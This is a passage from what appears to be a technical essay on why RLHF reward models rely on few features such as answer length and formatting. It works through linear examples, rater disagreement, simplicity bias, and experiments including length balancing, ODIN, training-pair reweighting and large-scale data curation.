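The two datasets that emphasise safety have the lowest connectivity to these general-purpose test pairs and the lowest accuracy. But PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test set came from it. With only four datasets, this is modest evidence that connectivity matters in practice.

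### Attributes that are hard to judge

Other attributes, such as whether a proof is correct, vary within pairs, but the network can't measure them reliably. Its best prediction of the raters' choices therefore gives some weight to anything easier to measure that tends to accompany a correct proof.

A made-up linear example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose raters value only quality. Quality and length each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.4. The network measures length exactly but measures quality with a reliability of 0.3, so 30% of the variance in its measurement comes from true quality and the rest is random error. Measured quality therefore has variance 1 / 0.3 = 3.33. Least squares finds the weight a on length and the weight b on measured quality that best predict what raters value, by solving

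a + 0.4b = 0.4

0.4a + 3.33b = 1

The solution is a = 0.29 and b = 0.26, so length gets a substantial weight even though no rater cares about it. Measured quality varies more, so a one-standard-deviation change in it still moves the score further (0.48, compared with 0.29 for length). The score has a correlation of 0.65 with length, although the correlation between length and true utility is only 0.4. The score's correlation with true quality, the only thing the raters value, is slightly lower than its correlation with length, at 0.62.

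A general rule gives the same result:

correlation of score with a feature = correlation of utility with that feature / R

This rule applies only to features that are inputs to the regression, and R is the multiple correlation, the correlation between the fitted score and true utility. The rule holds because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every input, so each feature has the same covariance with the score as with utility. But the score's standard deviation is only R times that of utility, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger correlation. In the example, R is 0.62, so a feature whose correlation with utility is 0.4 has a correlation of 0.4 / 0.62 = 0.65 with the score.

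The table repeats the calculation for different reliabilities. The raters' preferences are the same in every row.

| Reliability of measured quality | Weight on length | Weight on measured quality | Score variance explained by length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.40 | none | 100% |

According to work cited in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), models rely on spurious attributes partly because these correlate with the attributes that matter. The first row shows that the correlation is harmless by itself, since length gets no weight if the network measures quality perfectly.

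This rule may explain much of the gap that Singhal and colleagues found between a weak preference for length in the comparisons and a strong one in the scores. On WebGPT, picking the longer answer matches the raters' choice 55.7% of the time, and the reward model matches it 61.5% of the time. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, these accuracies imply correlations of 0.18 and 0.35 with the raters' judgements. The rule then predicts a correlation of about 0.5 between score and length for WebGPT, and about the same for Stack and RLCD. The measured correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so ordinary fitting to imperfect measurements could produce most of the effect. The rest might come from the training, or from the different set of answers on which Singhal and colleagues measured the correlations.

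Length may deserve some of its weight in the score. *One Bias After Another* cites a finding that spurious correlation alone doesn't explain length bias well, and that it helps to separate an answer's desirability from its information density. Removing length from the score can also do harm even when raters don't value length. In the example with a reliability of 0.3, using only measured quality lowers the score's correlation with true quality from 0.62 to 0.55.

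Removing length can also increase the weight on another surface feature. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this happens when a reward model relies on several correlated features that each provide some information about quality. Suppose we add formatting to the example, and it has a correlation of 0.4 with quality and 0.5 with length. Length and formatting then each get a weight of 0.20. If developers remove length, the weight on formatting rises to 0.29, and the score still depends partly on how the answer looks.

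### Raters who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people's choices without a record of who made which. Suppose half the raters score a joke at +1 point and the other half at −1. When two answers differ only in the joke, the first group chooses the one with the joke 73% of the time and the second group 27% of the time, which averages to 50%. The reward model therefore learns to ignore jokes, although every rater cares about them. If 60% of raters like jokes and 40% dislike them, the model learns to score a joke at only +0.19 points.

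Pooling raters' choices can even reverse their average preference. Suppose three of four raters find a medical warning slightly tedious and prefer the answer without it by 1 point, while the fourth has the condition in question and prefers the warning by 10 points. On average, the warning is worth 1.75 points. But the raters choose the answer without it 55% of the time, so that answer gets the higher score. The fourth rater almost always chooses the warning, but would also do so with a considerably weaker preference, so the choices reveal very little about how strong the preference is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks them by how often they win on average.

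Pooled choices can also be cyclic. Suppose answer A is brief, B is detailed and C is warm, and three raters rank them as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% split for every pair and reflects none of the raters' clear but different priorities.

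Dong and colleagues study how such cycles interact with φ by splitting a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible for any predictor of the pooled choices. The embedding loss comes from answers that raters distinguish but that are identical under φ. The agreement cost comes from preferences that are still visible in φ but that no single score can fit.

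The main theorem shows that, if the gaps between scores stay within certain limits, the excess loss is at least the sum of two terms. One grows with the average squared error from merging answers, and the other with the chance that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which every preference is clear. As φ makes finer distinctions, the merging error can't increase, and the guaranteed minimum for the cycle term can't decrease.

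They tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and people's judgements of chatbot conversations. The embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation gained dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one.

However, a richer representation can always match a coarser one, because the head can give equal scores to answers that the coarser one would have merged. If developers found the best possible scores for the whole population of choices, extra distinctions could never raise the total loss. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate level of detail, there must be another cause, such as fitting that stops short of the best scores.

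The result does show why a richer representation might not help. In the three-answer example, the difference between A and C matters to every rater. But a φ that merges A with C has exactly the same total loss as one that separates all three answers, so training does not favor the richer φ.

More data of the same kind can't solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no scores fit the choices exactly, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest choice probabilities that scores can produce. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, and by 6.6 points when they didn't.

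It is unclear how common cycles are in real preference data. Dong and colleagues cite a result that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. But one cycle among thousands of answers would affect very few pairs. Cancellation probably matters more when developers combine datasets than within a dataset such as Community Alignment, whose annotators differed mainly over formatting.

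### Simple features first

Real networks differ from the ideal statistical procedure assumed so far because they tend to learn simple predictive features before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the photographs left it perfect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this test and finds that networks generally do learn features of the photographs, judging by the most important directions in what they learn. A network may therefore learn a feature that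 barely affects its output, as Luo and colleagues found for user-friendliness.

*Position* (2026) describes evidence of a similar order of learning, in which networks first learn differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. In preference data, a difference in average length between chosen and rejected answers is the kind of pattern they would learn first. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites a finding that two-layer networks tend to depend on only a low-dimensional projection of their input. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which networks relied more on easy features even when harder ones predicted better.

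"Simple" has no single meaning in this literature. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions, and *Position* warns that the real bias may be towards frequent patterns. None of these works tests whether length is simpler than politeness for a network already trained on much of the internet.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more quantitative account. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost for each training label that it predicts imperfectly:

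total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

With few examples (small N), the simpler rule wins even if it predicts less well. The more complicated rule wins once there are enough examples that it shortens the description of the labels by more than the extra length needed to describe the rule itself.

For example, suppose counting words predicts 55.7% of choices and judging correctness predicts 70%, but the rule for judging correctness takes 10,000 more bits to describe. Judging correctness saves about 0.11 bits per pair when encoding the choices, so it makes up for its longer description after about 91,000 pairs. If random mistakes by raters halve both rules' advantage over guessing, the saving falls to 0.027 bits per pair, and making up the difference takes about 370,000 pairs. Noisy labels can therefore increase the number of comparisons a reward model needs before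 it moves beyond the simple rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with a misleading colour and a watermark. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded when the networks switched from one main feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations they tried. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

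The theory probably applies only loosely to reward models. It assumes rules that use entirely separate features, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have many partly predictive features that a network may blend. They also expect pretraining to make complicated rules easier to learn, so a reward model built on a language model should need fewer pairs than a network trained from scratch. More data doesn't always lead to better features. In some of their experiments, networks with enough data switched from the digit's shape to the watermark, which predicted the label better in training but was unreliable elsewhere. A reward model trained on millions of pairs could similarly learn the quirks of particular raters or chatbots.

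### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table shows what should happen to a low feature count if developers change one thing and keep the rest the same, under each form of failed transmission and under narrow choices.

| Change | Pairs don't separate the attributes | Network judges them badly | Raters disagree | Choices are narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied answers | Rises | May rise, as length becomes a worse stand-in for quality | Little change | No change |
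| More careful labels | No change | Rises if mistakes were slowing the learning | Little change | Rises |
| More data of the same kind | No change | Rises if the network learns to judge better | No change | No change |

Researchers would have to measure the count on the same test answers before and after each change.

Comparing more varied answers is the best test of whether the pairs were the problem. If the same raters, working under the same conditions, see pairs in which accuracy and length differ independently, their choices can reveal a preference for accuracy that didn't show in the old pairs. If their choices still follow length, they were already narrow. A failure to improve would be less conclusive, since Pukdee and colleagues found in a synthetic test that choosing pairs for better connectivity raised accuracy only when the gaps between the true scores were large enough to learn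 from. They also warn that editing a rejected answer to make the chosen one, an easy way to control what differs, can produce choices that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit.

If more data of the same kind raises the number of features, the choices must already have contained information that the reward model had missed. That would be strong evidence that narrow choices aren't the whole explanation. If the number stays flat, the cause could be narrow choices, inseparable attributes, or disagreement between raters. Attributes that differ in only a few pairs are an intermediate case, since a larger dataset would contain more of those pairs.

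Giving raters more time and a reference book may lead them to consider attributes they had ignored, so that their choices depend on more attributes. It may also just reduce random mistakes. In the linear example, random mistakes don't change the fitted weights on average, because they lower the correlation between length and the raters' judgements by the same factor as R. With limited data, however, fewer mistakes would help the network learn a harder attribute from fewer pairs, as in the example where halving the advantage over guessing raised the required number of pairs from 91,000 to 370,000. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by also collecting many more ordinary labels. If four or five times as much ordinary data raises the count as much as careful labels do, the raters' mistakes were probably the obstacle. If only the careful labels raise it, the raters are probably choosing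 on different grounds when they label carefully.

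## What changes when the data or the training objective is changed

Experiments that change a reward model's training can show whether the raters' choices limit it to a few features. Most of these experiments changed several things at once, so they don't always show whether the raters' choices depended on only a few features or the model failed to learn the others.

### Balancing the lengths

The longer answer won in 56% to 63% of pairs in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. If this imbalance is why reward models give longer answers higher scores, removing it should remove the effect.

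One way to remove the length imbalance is to group pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in steps of 10 tokens, and then balance the groups. For example, if the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer more often than it is 20 tokens shorter, this method discards pairs of the more common kind until the numbers match. It discards at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT and at least 26% in RLCD.

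Another method, random pairing, adds 25% more data. Each new pair marks the originally rejected answer to a prompt as chosen and uses an answer to a different prompt as the rejected one. These pairs train the reward model to prefer answers that address the prompt. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between score and answer length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
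|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| About half of the pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the reward model's preference for length, but also nearly all its ability to rank answers. It ranked 52.6% of about 1,600 test pairs correctly, with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is barely better than guessing. If differences between answers follow a bell curve, a reward model that lost only its preference for length would still have ranked about 60% of pairs correctly.

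Perhaps the original model had mostly learned a more refined use of length, such as strongly preferring the longer answer only when the gap in length is large. Balancing makes any such rule useless. This explanation would be consistent with the WebGPT raters' choices depending on few features, because their decisions would then contain little besides length that a reward model could learn.

However, the result for random pairing suggests that narrow choices can't be the whole explanation. Random pairing lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to 0.35, so the share of the variation in scores explained by length fell from 52% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy. The score therefore didn't need to depend so heavily on length to predict the raters' choices. The random pairs slightly favour shorter answers, because the chosen answers that are marked as rejected in them are a little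 longer on average, but this probably explains only a small part of the change.

The best evidence that comparisons contain information that ordinary training misses comes from Stack. The reward model trained on balanced data gave scores that had almost no correlation with length, and it still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly. Singhal and colleagues then trained a chatbot on this reward. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 for a chatbot trained on the ordinary reward. Its answers beat the other chatbot's in 57% of comparisons. The simulated judges tended to prefer longer answers on Stack, so length can't explain the wins.

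On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing the training pairs so that length no longer predicted which answer was chosen. An unequal number of long winners therefore can't be the main cause of the correlation on this dataset. The correlation is measured on ordinary answers, and the longer ones may contain more of whatever distinguishes a helpful reply from an unhelpful one. The chatbot trained on the balanced reward did worse than the ordinary one, winning only 44% of comparisons.

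### What the reward model learns during training

Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five epochs (passes through the data) to find out why the preference for length persists. After each epoch except the first, they recorded how much higher the model scored each chosen answer than the rejected one.

The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers was close to zero for most pairs, which suggests that the models had trouble learning from them. Among the rest, the larger the gap in favour of the chosen answer, the more often that answer was the longer one. When a model scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the choice, may have a disproportionate effect on training.

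But any score that rises with length, for any reason, would produce this pattern. The gap would be large whenever one answer was much longer, positive if that was the chosen answer and negative if it was the rejected one. Removing the easy pairs is a better test. Singhal and colleagues trained new models on about half the data, which they describe as the low-confidence examples. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Easy pairs therefore don't seem to explain the preference for length on WebGPT, where it is strongest.

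Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than those with 7 billion. This is some evidence that limited capacity wasn't the main obstacle to accuracy, though nearly doubling the size is a fairly weak test.

### Adding a few formatted pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately added a bias. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers graded by GPT-4, and deleted every example with the formatting they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the chosen one had bold text or a list.

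They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers for each kind of formatting. The two answers in each pair again differed only in that formatting. The table shows how often the formatted version won.

| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

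The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% is at most about 500. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 57.5% as evidence that a bias towards bold text remained after the deletion, but that figure is only about two standard errors above 50%.

A few hundred added pairs are enough because, after the deletion, no other pairs contain information about the value of bold text. The answers in each added pair also have the same content, so only the bold text can explain which one was chosen.

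This supports one part of the failed-transmission explanation. If a few hundred pairs that isolate an attribute can teach a preference, a reward model could easily fail to learn a preference when its data lacks such pairs. But bold text is very easy to detect. A few hundred pairs that differ only in whether a proof is valid might teach a reward model much less, because it also has to learn to recognise valid proofs.

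What the judge is asked may also matter. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average grade determined the preferred answer. The preferred answers were 13% longer than the others (198 words versus 175). In the AlpacaEval data, GPT-4 gave only an overall preference, and the preferred answers were 36% longer (325 words versus 239). Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading separate qualities first makes the verdict depend less on format. The comparison is only suggestive because the two datasets also have different prompts and answers, but it is consistent with the idea that preferences can depend on few features and that a better question can make them depend on more.

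### Separate heads for length and formatting

Developers can also keep the same data and change the training objective. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads that use the same internal vector φ. One was meant to score quality and the other length, and the sum of their scores had to predict the raters' choices. They added a second loss:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

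Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with two heads, one scoring quality and the other scoring length. One training penalty was lowest when the quality score had no correlation with length and the length score correlated perfectly with length. Another penalty kept the two heads' weights at right angles. They discarded the length head when they used the reward model to train a chatbot.

In the OpenAssistant conversations used to test the method, people chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model ranked 70.1% of the pairs correctly, and the quality head ranked 69.2% correctly even though its scores had a correlation of only −0.03 with length. This suggests that length contributed almost nothing to the ordinary model's accuracy.

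However, the results for two kinds of pairs give a different picture.

| | Correct when chosen answer is longer | Correct when rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN*'s quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of all pairs, and the quality head in about 73%, so even the quality head favoured longer answers more often than people did. This can happen because the loss uses the correlation over a batch of answers to different prompts. A head can satisfy the loss by scoring answers lower on prompts that need long ones, while still preferring the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

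The quality head nevertheless seems to have been an improvement. Eight college students compared chatbots whose answers had similar average lengths and preferred the ones trained with *ODIN*. But the method evidently removed much less of the preference for length than one would expect from a correlation of −0.03.

Zhang and colleagues extended this design to formatting. Bold text was so rare in their data that many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable, so they rearranged the pairs and skipped the extra loss for batches without bold text. They compared the result with deleting all pairs that contained formatted answers. The last column shows the average score across the four sections of RewardBench, after removing test pairs in which only one answer had the formatting.

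| Training | Bold version wins | List version wins | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Separate formatting head | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

Deletion removed 57% of the training data, which probably explains the lower accuracy. The separate head removed the preference for formatting just as well, without lowering overall accuracy. The resulting reward model has two fewer surface features, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose by only about a point, so it doesn't seem to have learned much about content in place of formatting.

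### Reweighting the training pairs

*ODIN* requires developers to name the unwanted feature and write a program that measures it. *Patterning in Practice* instead starts from a reward model's mistakes on a benchmark and estimates which training pairs contributed to them.

The benchmark is RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in Easy comparisons and the incorrect one in Hard comparisons. The researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on Skywork preference data, then added noise to its weights to generate 400 versions, each close to the original and reasonably accurate on the training data.

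Across these versions, they measured whether the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs tended to rise and fall with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. If a pair's loss and the Hard loss fall together, giving that pair more weight in training should lower the Hard loss. They call this measure a susceptibility:

χ = −covariance(loss on part of the benchmark, loss on the pair − average training loss)

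A negative χ means that extra weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers then aimed to raise the Easy loss by 2 units, lower the Normal loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 2. They calculated the smallest changes to the pairs' weights that should achieve this, to a first approximation, and retrained the reward model with the new weights. The average weight was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

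The approximation assumes small changes, but the changes here are large. The researchers acknowledge that the theory supplies only a direction, and that the evidence that it is useful for changes this large comes from experiments. Estimating the susceptibilities also took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs.

The results in the next table are averages over five training runs, except in the last row. The right-hand columns show the content and style advantages, in standard deviations, calculated from the accuracies with the same bell-curve model as before.

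| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Weights based on length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 0.43 | −0.34 |

Reweighting with three targets raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. The style advantage fell by about two thirds, while the content advantage hardly changed. So the reward model relies less on style, but it doesn't seem to have learned anything new about correctness. The target also included a lower Normal loss, yet Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On RewardBench 2, which the researchers used to choose the target but not to calculate the weights, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

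An increase in effective dimensionality after debiasing doesn't show that a reward model has gained a new feature. Suppose style contributes 6 units to the variance of a score and three kinds of content contribute 1 unit each. The participation ratio, a measure of effective dimensionality, is 9² / (36 + 3), or about 2.1. If developers reduce the contribution of style to 1, the ratio rises to 4, even though the model uses the same four attributes.

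Results for separate subjects also suggest that reweighting can only make the reward model rely more on content it can already judge. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat, where Normal accuracy was 73.2% before reweighting, but stayed at about 29% in programming, where Normal accuracy was only 52.2%. The best evidence against this is that Normal accuracy in chat rose from 73.2% to 77.7% when the researchers set 15 separate targets for five subjects. But the weights were designed to improve accuracy on RM-Bench, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

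SteerRM, another method that the paper uses for comparison, supports the same interpretation. It suppresses internal features associated with Markdown in an existing reward model, without retraining it. In the best of its main results, Hard accuracy rose by 10.3 points and Normal accuracy fell by 0.2. Much of the improvement on Hard comparisons evidently doesn't require further training.

### Is reweighting just a penalty on length?

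The new weights tended to be lower for pairs with a longer chosen answer, but the correlation was only −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no correlation with lists and headings, so they depended little on formatting apart from length.

To test whether length alone would be enough, the researchers calculated a second set of weights from the difference in word count. With these weights, the reward model preferred the plainer style, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points in a single run (last row of the table). They take this as evidence that patterning does more than penalise length.

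However, the length-based weights were much more extreme, ranging from about 3.4 down to −1.5. They reversed the raters' choice in any pair whose length difference was between 0.4 and 1 standard deviations above average. The researchers acknowledge that a milder version might have done much better. The comparison shows that this length rule was too strong, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned one would do worse than patterning.

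One of patterning's failures shows how hard it is to remove a preference for length without also removing a legitimate preference. With three targets, Easy accuracy on RM-Bench's harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them.

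When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy on the harmless requests recovered to 83.0%, and overall Hard accuracy stayed at 57.0%. In these pairs, a preference for length and a preference for helping favor the same answer, so the method had weakened both. Much of what the reward model had learned about unnecessary refusals apparently came from a few thousand of the 74,508 pairs.

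The same weights also worked on other Gemma 2 models without being re-estimated. They raised Hard accuracy from 41.5% to 57.6% in a model with 2 billion parameters and from 44.3% to 57.9% in one with 27 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points. The weights therefore capture something about both the data and how Gemma models learn from it.

Before reweighting, the three Gemma models had very similar results. A model more than ten times as large, trained on the same pairs, scored only 4 points higher on Normal accuracy and 3 points higher on Hard accuracy. If the smaller model's limited ability to judge content were the main problem, we would expect a much larger difference.

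### Curating millions of pairs

The developers of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series changed the data, using people and language models to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. They trained networks with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces their RM-Bench results, and the table compares some of them with those of the original Skywork model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content | Style |
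|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.87 | 0.23 |

Unlike reweighting, curation raised Hard accuracy without lowering Easy accuracy, and it raised Normal accuracy substantially. The content advantage more than doubled, so these reward models seem to be better at judging content. Since they use the same Llama network as the original model, a limit of the network can't have caused that model's poor results.

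The Llama model's lead over the Qwen model of the same size may be partly specific to RM-Bench, because the Qwen model was more accurate on the grade-school mathematics test in *One Bias After Another*. Still, even the Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters has higher Normal and Hard accuracy than the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters trained on the older data.

This is strong evidence that the old training data limited what reward models learned, but it doesn't show why. Curation changed the number of pairs, the range of answers, and the labels at once. The old choices may have contained enough information about correctness, so that the models only needed more examples, or they may often have followed style until curation replaced them with better ones. To distinguish these explanations, the developers would have to train on 26 million uncurated pairs labelled in the old way, or have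 the new labellers judge the old pairs again.

The gains also differ by network. On Normal comparisons, the V2 models based on Qwen3 improved from 78.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85.7% at 8 billion, a larger gain than the Gemma models had on the old data. A larger network may help more when the data contain more to learn.

### Collecting answers that differ more

Curation selects from existing answers, so it can't reveal a preference about something on which all the answers agree. The Community Alignment dataset (2025) was an attempt to fix this by changing how the answers were generated.

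A survey of about 15,000 people in five countries compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The preferences varied significantly more than the answers. Many people therefore wanted a kind of answer that ordinary sampling from the models would seldom have offered them.

Suppose a language model answers questions about family duties from an individualist point of view 95% of the time and from a traditional one 5% of the time. If it writes two answers independently, their points of view differ only 9.5% of the time. Even with four answers, all four are individualist for 81% of prompts. A rater with traditional values then has to choose on some other basis, such as clarity or formatting, and the reward model learns nothing about those values from those prompts.

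The developers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which producing one kind of answer makes the next one less likely to be of the same kind. They had one model write four answers together and told it to make the answers reflect diverse values. They report that this significantly improved how well training methods learned preferences that vary between people.

This is among the more direct evidence for failed transmission. The survey shows that people had preferences that ordinary candidate answers couldn't reveal, and more varied answers made some of those preferences learnable. This evidence is about differences in values, and doesn't necessarily apply to accuracy or sound reasoning, where the problem may be that raters can't easily tell which answer is better.

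More varied answers don't guarantee that a reward model will use many independent features. On the finished dataset, a single shared direction accounted for all of the improvement over the base reward model.
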